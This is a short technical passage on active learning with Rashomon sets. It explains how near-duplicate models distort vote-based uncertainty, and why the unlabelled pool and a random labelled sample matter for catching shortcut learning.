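Near-duplicates can also distort the vote. With two labels, if 90 of 100 equally weighted trees make identical predictions, the entropy can't exceed 0.33, even on an example where the other 10 all disagree with them. An earlier version, *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (Nguyen, Hoffman and McCormick, 2025), keeps one tree for each distinct pattern of predictions and reports accuracy gains of up to 20% over standard approaches on five datasets.

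Neither study used penalised neural networks, whose Rashomon sets nobody can list in full. Retraining under penalties produces only a few models, and a later one may combine rules from earlier models or be inaccurate. A developer would have to discard inaccurate models before taking the vote. Otherwise, the vote would flag examples for review that are difficult only for a bad model.

As with DivDis, the unlabelled examples must include some where the shortcut fails, or the models that use it will agree with the models that don't. If all the models make the same mistake, comparing their votes won't reveal it, so the developer should also label a random sample.
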